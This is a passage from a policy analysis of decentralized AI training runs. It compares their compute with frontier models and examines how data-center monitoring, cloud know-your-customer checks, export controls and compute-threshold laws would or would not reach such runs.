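| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | Pretraining | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | Anyone, mostly consumer cards |
| Reliquary | November 2026 | Reinforcement learning | 9 billion | 10^21 | Anyone, plus a central trainer |

### The distance to the largest runs

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. The most powerful active network it found was Templar, which ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second and was then training Covenant-72B. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train at about 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, some 300 times faster.

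At its speed, Templar could perform about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI made the same calculation for two much larger networks, Folding@home and Bitcoin, to see how far decentralized training might grow. Folding@home is a volunteer project that simulates proteins on people's own computers. Bitcoin's chips can't train models, so Epoch AI calculated how large an AI data center could be bought for the estimated $30 billion that the network's equipment is worth.

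| Computing resource | Speed (FLOP per second) | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Agora, useful arithmetic only | 9 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^22 |
| Templar | 9 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^27 |
| AI site worth as much as the Bitcoin network | About 3.5 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^27 |

The figure for Templar may be too high, because the roughly 200 B200s behind Covenant-72B could reach 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second only at their full theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed that the chips at the Microsoft site would reach 30% of their theoretical speed. With the same assumption, Templar would be about 1,000 times slower than the site instead of 300, unless it had far more peers in December than on average.

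Epoch AI based its forecast on growth rates. The compute used in decentralized training runs had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for the leading models was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years (4^5 = 1,024). Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would be mid-2031.

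It argues that the trend is unlikely to last that long. Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, it estimates that today's networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and run for longer, allowing training runs with 50 to 5,000 times more compute. It concludes that fast growth could continue for three to six years, but that decentralized runs are unlikely to catch up this decade.

Two of these figures don't fit the rest of the analysis. Folding@home's peak was only 2.7 times Templar's speed, and the Bitcoin-sized site would be about 390 times faster, so the range of 30 to 3,000 must refer to a smaller network. At 20-fold annual growth, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years. Correcting them strengthens the main conclusion, because growth at the current rate would reach Epoch AI's upper limit well before it closed the gap.

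### Are Folding@home and Bitcoin good comparisons?

Folding@home is useful evidence of how many people will lend their computers, but weaker evidence of how much training those computers could do. At its peak in 2020, it had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million ordinary processors. Kryś and colleagues warn against translating its speed directly into AI training, which is a very different kind of work. Protein simulations also divide into pieces that fit on an ordinary graphics card, whereas a worker in INTELLECT-2 had to hold 62 GB of weights.

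Newer cards are much faster, however. Folding@home's cards averaged about 8 × 10^12 FLOP per second, compared with roughly 10^14 for an RTX 5090. If 280,000 RTX 5090 owners joined a training run and achieved Agora's 22%, they could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Folding@home. But that would take almost 850 times as many machines as Agora attracted in total, and they would all have to stay for the full 100 days. Folding@home also reached its peak when volunteers wanted to help with coronavirus research, and people may be less willing to help an AI company.

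Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them. Its miners earn new coins for calculations that anyone can check almost instantly and that need hardly any data transfer or memory. An AI network has to find paying customers for its models or persuade contributors to accept a token that might lose its value, and it has to use computing power to check their work. Kryś and colleagues estimate that the leading decentralized AI startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, roughly a 200th of the $30 billion in Bitcoin equipment.

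The comparison also depends heavily on the measure. The Bitcoin network is equal in cost to an AI site of about one gigawatt, but it would draw about 14 gigawatts at the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for the mining equipment. Bitcoin is therefore better evidence that a decentralized network can become very large than it is of how large an AI network will become.

Epoch AI also considers the world's existing AI chips, which it estimates are equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest single sites have about 300,000, or less than 2%. A network that attracted 1% of the total would have about half as much hardware as one of those sites. Using AI chips avoids the problem of unsuitable equipment, but nobody knows how many are idle or how many owners would lend them to a public project.

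### Growth in 2026

The runs published in 2026 fall short of the earlier trend of 20-fold growth a year. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came out 15 months earlier, whereas the earlier trend would have given a 42-fold increase. The actual increase is about fivefold a year, the same rate that Epoch AI gives for the leading models, so the gap between decentralized runs and those models did not shrink. Covenant-72B also falls within the range that Epoch AI had reported in December, and Pluralis-8B, four months later, was much smaller. Two runs are not much evidence for a growth rate, and a larger project could already be under way. But to match the earlier trend, a run would need about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, about 20 times as much as Covenant-72B used.

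Bandwidth does not seem to be the main obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that better compression would let a project like INTELLECT-1 train a model eight times larger. Under the usual rule that training text should grow in proportion to model size, this would take 64 times as much compute. Covenant-72B came close to that size, with seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, but it used about the same amount of text, so its compute rose only eightfold. The dip in participation suggests that the project was short of machines rather than bandwidth.

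A reinforcement learning run does not need to match the total compute of the leading models, because it starts from a pretrained model. One hundred days on Templar would provide about 200 times the compute estimated for INTELLECT-2, or about 60 times with the 30% assumption. The gain in practice would be smaller, because memory speed limits rollout workers more than arithmetic speed does.

Covenant-72B's peers would also avoid the problem that household machines have too little memory for the largest models. Eight B200s have about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 8-bit precision. Miahi and Belilovsky, who trained the models on grail, also co-wrote *Covenant-72B*, so people with experience of both kinds of run already work together.

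## What data-center monitoring can still see

Governments can find large data centers from the outside, but decentralized reinforcement learning doesn't need many of them. Only the trainer has to be in one place, and in the open runs so far it has been small. Even when a large site generates the rollouts, outside observers would have trouble distinguishing that work from serving customers.

### Finding large sites

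An Nvidia H100 uses about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. The comparison comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. Satellites can photograph the substations and transmission lines such a site needs, and the site gives off a lot of heat. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible to satellites. The draft also suggests inspecting aluminum smelters, which use similar amounts of power, in case someone has secretly converted one into a data center.

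Sales records can reveal smaller sites too, because chip and server makers know who bought their products. Even a secret government project probably got its chips from a supplier that kept records. Smuggling weakens this method, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Construction workers, cooling technicians and whistleblowers can also provide information.

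Scher and colleagues rate how well each method works for clusters of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. These are their ratings for one country checking another:

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – | – | – |
| Electricity use | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – | – |
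| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | – |
| Sales and supply records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | – |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | – |

Power use is a poor clue to a site with about 1,000 chips, which draw around 1 megawatt. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, notes that outsiders can't identify such a site by its power draw. Large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also run continuously. The survey cites estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Investigators could plausibly check every site above 10 megawatts, but a 1-megawatt site could be one of many thousands. They also need utilities to cooperate, and utility records miss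 any site that generates its own power.

### What counts as a cluster

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made the owners of very large clusters report them to the US government. The text in the Federal Register (2023) asked for each cluster's location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster had to meet three conditions:

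- All its machines were in a single data center.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- Together they could perform at least 10^20 operations per second for training AI, in theory.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the size condition set a threshold of roughly 100,000 H100s. The order did not specify a number format, and the threshold would have been about 50,000 if 8-bit operations counted. A company with ten sites of 20,000 H100s each would have had no cluster to report, although a separate duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the chips were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

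Scher and colleagues propose a much lower limit of 16 H100-equivalents, in either speed or memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory and cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". Every cluster above the limit would have to be in a declared facility that is open to inspection.

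The proposed treaty sets its limit at 16 H100s partly because of how long a training run would take. At half their 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban would begin. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. The plan is to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and those above 100 within 100 days, but it allows two years for the smallest.

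The calculation assumes that each group of 16 chips works alone. A hundred such groups contributing to one run could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, so the definition also has to cover chips that work together from different locations.

### The parts of a reinforcement learning run

The trainer is still a cluster, but a small run can use a tiny one. INTELLECT-2's trainer did at most about 8 × 10^18 FLOP in each 22-minute step. That would take about 20 H100s running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, which is slightly more than the proposed limit and about a 5,000th of the executive order's limit. On the grail platform, the trainer was a single Nvidia B200, equivalent to about 2.3 H100s.

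A run the size of Beam would have a trainer large enough for inspectors to look for. If Beam's 1,920 training chips and 8,576 rollout chips drew as much power as H100s, the whole run would need about 10 megawatts and the trainer alone about 2. Satellites easily find sites that use 10 megawatts, but Scher and colleagues rate satellites only somewhat useful for finding a site as small as the main one would be if the rollouts moved elsewhere. Sales records and inspections would still work for a site of that size.

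The rollout workers in INTELLECT-2 met none of the executive order's conditions. They were spread across many places and downloaded new weights at an average of 590 megabits per second, about 1/170 of the speed the order specifies. Most volunteers' machines would also be below the 16-chip limit, since a gaming card such as the RTX 5090 has about a tenth of an H100's speed.

Each INTELLECT-2 worker had to hold 62 GB of weights, so 21 of them would together need more than 1,280 GB of memory. Under the draft treaty's clause about working together, the whole run would therefore be one cluster outside a declared facility, which would be illegal. Finding the run would be much harder than banning it, because Scher and colleagues list no useful method for locating a single H100-equivalent, and most volunteers have less computing power than that.

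| Part of the run | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer of INTELLECT-2 or grail | Far too small | Slightly above or below the limit |
| Trainer of a run like Beam | Too small | Covered |
| One volunteer's gaming machine | Too small | Too small on its own |
| One server with eight B200s | Too small | Covered |
| All the machines in a run together | Outside the definition, because they are in different places | Covered, because they work together |
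| Large site that only generates rollouts | Covered above 50,000 to 100,000 H100s | Covered |

Covenant-72B, the largest open pretraining run, expected each participant to have a server with eight B200s, which is equivalent to about 18 H100s. The proposed limit would therefore apply to each participant separately, and sales records could help a regulator find them. The organizers of a run on gaming cards would have to recruit more people, but the regulator would have much less to look for.

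### Telling training from inference

A site that generates rollouts does the same kind of computing as one that answers customers' questions. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* notes that the two often use the same software, such as vLLM and SGLang.

Ordinary training is easier to recognize than inference because many chips work in step, which chips answering separate requests don't need to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, whose training made the data center's power draw jump by tens of megawatts. Training also uses about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference.

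Three studies from 2026 tested whether monitors could use these differences:

| Study | What it measured | Test conditions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | Nine readings built into the chip, once per second | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | Current in the chip's power cable, 10 million times per second | 930 recordings from one Nvidia H200 | 97% accuracy |
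| Kimpson and colleagues | Power use of a whole facility, at least twice per second | Simulated data | At least 96% of training runs found, with 1% false alarms |

Rahman and Tajdari's readings include power, temperature and memory use, and reveal nothing about the model or its data. Their classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. At that rate, 10,000 chips all serving customers would produce about 300 false alarms per check, although an inspector could reduce that number by choosing a stricter setting. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87% on the hardest disguised training runs that the classifier had not seen before. The method also needs tamper-resistant chips, because an operator who controls the software could otherwise report false readings.

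Gargiulo and Kulp avoid that problem by using the inspector's own probe. They found that the clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip changes the weights. Attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28 to 69%, and a classifier trained on other disguises still caught most attempts. But the inspector needs physical access to the chips, and the study covered only models with 4 to 21 billion parameters on a single chip.

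Kimpson and colleagues look for AI training using only a meter on the building's power supply. Large training runs alternate about once per second between heavy computing and a quieter phase in which the chips exchange results. They search for this rhythm with a sonar technique that can follow a signal as its frequency drifts. In their simulations, the best method of disguising training escaped detection for a whole day in 13% of runs, but it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, as of April 2026, no published study had given false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. The new simulations begin to provide them, but real facilities may behave differently.

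These methods are meant to detect chips that are training a model, but a rollout worker only runs the model, so even a perfect detector would classify its work as inference. None of the tests appears to have included rollouts. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference can have a training-like rhythm, so a site that generates rollouts in waves might be flagged as training. Their test would count this as an error, even though the site was contributing to training.

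The trainer does compute gradients, but perhaps at an unusual pace. Facility-meter monitoring relies on cycles of roughly 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while INTELLECT-2's trainer updated its weights about once every 2.75 minutes. Shorter passes within each update might produce a faster rhythm, but the simulations did not cover this case. Every training recording in Gargiulo and Kulp's study contained at least one update, but a 5-second recording like theirs would miss most of INTELLECT-2's. Longer recordings could help with both problems.

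Putting the trainer and the rollout workers in the same building might not hide the trainer. In the simulations, the meter still detected training that made up only a fifth of the AI load. The trainer in Beam's run had about 18% of the chips, which is close to that share.

Steady activity can help distinguish rollout generation from serving customers, but not from other steady jobs, such as processing a large archive of documents. A rollout site can stay busy at all hours because the trainer has its tasks ready in advance, while customer demand rises and falls. The network traffic isn't obvious either, since grail's weight updates averaged only 2.4 megabits per second per worker.

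Inspectors inside the site could learn more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a fingerprint and the time of all data entering or leaving a data center. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounted for the traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes devices that sample the data entering and leaving each chip, and suggests that they might also confirm which weights are in memory. Repeating that check could expose a rollout site, because its weights change every few minutes, while the weights of a model serving customers usually stay the same for much longer. Both proposals require the operator to allow the equipment on site, and neither would be practical in thousands of homes.

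### The dispute over leading models

In March 2025, Transformer gave two further reasons why decentralized training was not yet a policy problem. A leading run would still need sites too big to hide, and the construction of fiber links between smaller sites would be easy to track. Reinforcement learning was the likely exception, although Epoch AI's Ege Erdil cautioned, "We don't know about this new paradigm of RL". Later experiments support treating it as an exception. Rollout workers on grail received their updates over the public internet, so a regulator could not rely on tracking new fiber to find them.

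Kryś and colleagues agree that these methods make training harder to detect, but argue that the leading developers will keep their advantage. Better communication methods let developers use scattered chips but don't reduce the number they need. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralized projects discover. The most advanced chips are too expensive for most people, partly because of fast memory, which accounts for nearly half their cost. Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so a regulator that registered the largest sites first would soon cover most of the supply.

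This argument is a good one for today's leading models, since the largest decentralized runs have used about 1,000 times less compute. But it depends on who owns the chips, not on whether the work requires large sites. The 8,576 chips that generated Beam's rollouts would fit in about 1,070 eight-chip servers, each drawing around 10 kilowatts, a tenth of the power used by the smallest data centers in the estimates. The difficulty for an open project is persuading the owners of that many servers to take part. If it succeeded, power meters and satellites would give little warning. A run as small as INTELLECT-2 doesn't need that many servers.

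### One company with several large sites

A company that spreads a run across its own large data centers is much easier to find. In Epoch AI's plan for a run across 23 American sites, the smallest site would use 300 megawatts and hold about 110,000 chips. That site could perform roughly 6 × 10^20 operations per second, six times the executive order's reporting threshold, so the company would have had to report every site. The 4,800 kilometers of fiber between them would also need permits in several states.

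Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to spread a run across sites only when it needs more power than one place can supply, which happens at around 10 gigawatts. Even then, each site would probably use hundreds of megawatts or more.

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell what those sites are doing. Epoch AI notes that much of the computing in such a project would go to rollouts and generated training data instead of pretraining. A company that already serves customers from many data centers could generate rollouts on the same chips when demand is low, without new buildings or cables. Outside observers would know where the chips were and who owned them, but only the company's records or equipment inside the sites could show how much of the computing went to training.

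## Cloud customer checks and rented hardware

A company that rents out computers knows which account used which chips and who paid, information that satellite images cannot show. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would use this information, and some versions would require the companies to report their largest customers. The rules suit a customer who rents thousands of chips from one provider. An open reinforcement learning run may instead depend on hundreds of people who each rent very little or use their own machines.

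### What a customer check needs

In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that companies renting out AI chips be required to identify their customers, as banks have long had to do. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, each provider would add up a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal compute threshold. The provider would not look at the customer's data or code. A full know-your-customer (KYC) check would also cover who ultimately owns the customer's company, who runs it, and what it wants the chips for.

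Providers already collect much of this information for billing and fraud detection, including the number and type of chips, the hours used and the network traffic. The survey therefore rates usage records as workable today. According to the survey, identity checks should need some engineering but no new research. The main problem it raises is coordination, because if one provider turns a customer away, the customer can go to another provider or country.

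The scheme assumes that one customer's usage shows how big a project is. That assumption fails for INTELLECT-2 even if every provider does its job. The run's rollouts took at most about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for each of 800 machines. One H100 running at 30% of its peak could do that much in less than two days. Each machine's share is about 1/240,000 of 10^25 FLOP, the lower of the two usual thresholds. A provider that issued warnings at a tenth of that threshold would not have flagged an average contributor.

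### From the 2024 proposal to the bills of 2026

The US government proposed its own version in January 2024. The Department of Commerce (2024) based the proposal on two executive orders. Executive Order 13984, a 2021 order about foreign hackers who rent American servers, lets the department require US cloud providers to verify foreign users' identities, keep records on them, and restrict some of them. Executive Order 14110 was the Biden order on AI. Rapa and Evans, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*, explain that the duties would also have reached foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

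The proposal would have required each provider to write a "customer identification program". Providers would have had to collect identifying information about all their customers but verify it only for foreign ones. An American who rented a server from an American cloud provider to generate rollouts would only have had to state who they were.

The Department of Commerce's proposal also defined the AI models that concerned the government as those trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk or that someone could easily modify to do so. INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters, meets the size requirement, but Reliquary's 9-billion-parameter model does not. A cloud provider hosting one rollout worker could see roughly how big the model was but would have little idea what it could do.

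The department does not appear to have made the proposal final. Executive Order 14110 ended a year later, which removed the basis for the proposal's AI provisions. In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a much weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said these countries should not "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy."

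Renting was possible because export rules dealt with shipments, and a Chinese company that rents time on someone else's chips in Singapore receives no shipment. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to an office elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this requirement in May.

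Two measures from January 2026 aimed to control remote use of restricted chips. One was the Remote Access Security Act, which cleared the US House by a wide margin (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would bring remote use of controlled chips under export law. In the same month, a licensing rule in the Federal Register (2026) required buyers in some chip exports to run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorized users from connecting remotely, and exporters to list remote users from eight countries, including China and Russia.

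Around the same time, the government reopened a route for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes this decision and the push to restrict cloud access as mixed signals about U.S. goals.

### The November 2026 rule

The strongest measure so far is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to an overseas data center that provides "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the bureau issued the rule under a 2018 export control law without the usual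 advance notice.

One company behind the concern is Megaspeed, a data center operator with an office in Singapore. It is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026). Exporters now also need a license to ship any advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt from this shipping requirement if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

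"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16), so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That is less than a hundredth of the roughly 100,000 H100s at which Executive Order 14110 required a cluster report.

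The limit is low enough to catch a Chinese company that rents hardware for a run like Beam's. If Beam's 10,496 chips were H100s, they would be about 14 times the limit. A project the size of INTELLECT-2 would fall below it, since 760 H100s at 30% of their peak could do all of its arithmetic in about two days.

The rule is harder to sidestep than a check at the time of sale. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also applies when a data center starts serving such customers after buying the chips. Data centers that already served them have 90 days to get a license. Data centers and exporters must look into who owns their customers, directly or indirectly, which amounts to a know-your-customer (KYC) duty. Because the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, a data center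 that relies on the exemption has to know something about the work its customers run.

The rule adds up the compute of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. It is unclear whether this covers rollout workers at several sites. They hold the same model and draw on the same pool of tasks, but they don't need to communicate with each other, and their hosts may be unrelated businesses with a customer in common. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important topics for public comments, which the bureau is accepting until January 19, 2027.

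The rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries, so it leaves most decentralized training alone. An American or European project could rent any number of overseas chips without triggering this license requirement. The rule also concerns overseas data centers, so a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States seems to be a matter for the unfinished 2024 proposal or for Congress. The rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule's controls on some model weights could have affected projects that send weights to workers around the world, if those controls had covered their models.

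### Large clouds, marketplaces and volunteers

How much a customer check reveals depends on who supplies the machine.

| Source of the machine | Who would face a check | Who would do it | What the provider would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud | The account holder, and under some rules the owners of its company | The cloud | Chips, hours, traffic and payments for all of that customer's machines there |
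| Marketplace for other people's machines | The renter, if the rules cover marketplaces | The marketplace, or possibly each machine's owner | The marketplace sees the payment, and the owner sees the machine |
| Volunteer's own computer | Nobody | Nobody | The volunteer sees the project's software, and the project sees rollouts and an account |

Customer checks are easiest at a large cloud, which has staff to run them and usually knows who pays its biggest bills. A company that generated all its rollouts there would be about as visible as one that pretrained a model there, although the cloud might not know which the company was doing. In an open run, the cloud might host only the trainer. INTELLECT-2's trainer needed about 20 H100s, which is not an unusual number for one customer to rent.

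Online marketplaces let small data centers and individuals rent out machines by the hour. The marketplace takes the payment and can ask for identification, while the machine's owner can measure what the machine does but may not know the renter's name. The 2024 proposal's duties for foreign resellers come close to covering this business, but a website that connects renters with independent owners doesn't necessarily resell an American cloud's service. An American marketplace might itself count as a cloud provider. A rule would have to settle whether the marketplace or the machine's owner is responsible.

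The rental bill would be too small to attract attention. Four RTX 5090s, which together have enough memory for QwQ-32B, would cost about $470 for two weeks at the May 2026 price of $0.35 an hour each.

When volunteers contribute their own computers, there is no rental to check. If anyone is the customer, it is the project that receives the computing power. Asking volunteers to verify the identity of an organization like Prime Intellect would add little, since the company announced its run publicly. Projects could instead verify volunteers' identities, but so far they have required only an account and valid rollouts.

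Some contributors to a run rent their machines. The cloud provider may know such a contributor's name, and the project knows their account, but neither has a reason to match the two. A regulator would need records from both to find out how much of a run's computing was done on rented machines.

### One run in many small parts

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller workloads on different clouds to avoid oversight. The term comes from banking, where "structuring" means splitting a large cash deposit into smaller ones that each stay below the reporting limit. For example, if providers had to issue a warning when a customer reached half of a compute threshold, a customer who used 40% of the threshold at each of three providers would trigger no warning, despite using 120% in total.

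Methods such as DiLoCo have made it more practical to divide a pretraining run this way. Kryś and colleagues note that the groups of machines in INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes. They think providers might still detect a divided run by monitoring how much data a group of machines exchanges and with which internet addresses, but they expect this to be difficult unless providers share what they see. They are unsure how likely anyone is to try it and consider work on KYC rules too slow given the risk.

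Reinforcement learning leaves providers with even less to compare. Rollout workers exchange nothing with each other, and to each provider their work looks like ordinary model serving. A company with users in many countries may well rent chips from several clouds, so the pattern across providers also has an innocent explanation.

An open run also differs from structuring in a legally important way, because structuring implies that one party is hiding its total compute. The contributors to INTELLECT-2 were separate people using separate accounts, and each could have passed an honest identity check. Better checks would expose a company using several names, but they would not connect hundreds of real people working on the same model.

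### Sharing records, checking marketplaces and identifying the payer

Providers could close the gap in the three-cloud example by reporting each customer's chip-hours to a common register. A government agency or another neutral body could run the register and add up the hours. It would need to reliably recognize the same customer at different providers, including when the customer rents through subsidiaries, so the system would depend on ownership checks like those in the November rule.

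The privacy objection is serious because a register would show how much computing every large AI company buys and from whom, which competitors would want to know. Egan and Heim's approach limits the damage by counting chip-hours without looking at data or code. But chip-hour counts don't distinguish rollouts from ordinary service, so the register would flag every company with a popular chatbot. To sort them out, the agency would have to trust customers' descriptions of their work or inspect the work itself, which the design was supposed to avoid. A register is still useful against a single company that divides a run, because the agency could question that one customer. It does little about an open run, because each contributor would have only a small total under their own name.

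Requiring marketplaces to check customers would cover a type of supplier that rules for large clouds can miss. A marketplace could check each renter once for all the owners who use it, which would cost much less than having every owner do it. The cost could still be high relative to the income from small rentals. For example, a $1 identity check would take most of the $1.40 earned by renting out one RTX 5090 for four hours.

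Smaller cloud companies would face a similar problem with any fixed cost per customer. Their trade group, the i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized businesses, commented on the 2024 proposal in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). Exempting small rentals would remove most of this burden, but it would exempt most of the renters who might contribute to an open run. Stricter rules could also push contributors toward marketplaces in other countries. Marketplace checks therefore seem worth the cost mainly for larger rentals, such as the eight-chip servers that participants in Covenant-72B were expected to have.

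The Cloud Security Act's voluntary reports would burden providers and their customers the least, but they depend on a provider becoming suspicious, and a $470 rental that runs an openly available model gives a provider little reason for suspicion.

Placing the duty on whoever pays for the run fits decentralized reinforcement learning better. The November rule already goes partway, because it covers compute provided "to or for" companies from the listed countries and so can apply even when the account is in another name. A broader rule could require anyone who buys rollouts from many suppliers to identify themselves and report the total. Only one organization would then be on record instead of 800 contributors, which would intrude much less on people's privacy. The buyer would also know the total without help from any cloud, since it has to count the rollouts to pay for them.

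Such a duty would have gaps. A payer may be in a country that doesn't cooperate, and a contributor who receives digital tokens may not know who is behind them. If volunteers work for free, there is no payer, and the duty would have to fall on the coordinator, which in many runs would also be the payer. The duty would also need a threshold, or it would apply to a university group that buys a few hundred dollars' worth of rollouts.

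## Compute thresholds and the counting of generated text

A compute threshold applies to a model regardless of where it was trained, so on paper it can cover a run on a thousand gaming cards that would go undetected by power meters or cloud providers. But every open run so far has stayed far below the thresholds now in law, and the main duties in the American laws apply only to companies with large revenues.

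### The four laws

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider, who develops the model and places it on the EU market, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, though the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over their interpretation. The *Guidelines* also suggest a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose and its provider has lighter duties, such as having a copyright policy.

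Three American states call a model above a threshold of 10^26 operations a frontier model. California did so first, in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York followed in its RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois followed in SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

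Under the state laws, any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report on it, with details such as its release date and intended uses, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large" developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of its internal risk assessments. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

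| Law | Threshold | Does reinforcement learning count? | Does generating rollouts count? | Who bears the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | The provider, whatever its revenue |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Yes | Probably | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Yes | Probably | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
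| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Yes | Probably | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |

The revenue condition excludes today's decentralized projects from the main duties, however much compute they use. The field's leading startups had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, but that was investment, not revenue, and a volunteer network may have no revenue at all. A rich contributor's income would not count unless the contributor controlled the developer, was controlled by it, or shared an owner with it. New York's law might once have reached further. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it originally defined large developers by compute, and the 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold.

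### Which generated text counts

The EU guidelines require providers to count the compute used to generate training data, including data they throw away. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. This matters a good deal for a run like INTELLECT-2, whose trainer probably used less than a tenth of the rollouts.

Providers may leave out the compute spent on evaluations, on training a separate model that scores answers, and on generating publicly accessible synthetic data. The European Commission allows the last exception because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. It is unclear whether an open project that published its rollouts could leave out the compute used to generate them. The Commission's reason applies better to text that a developer finds online than to text that a project has generated itself and can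 count.

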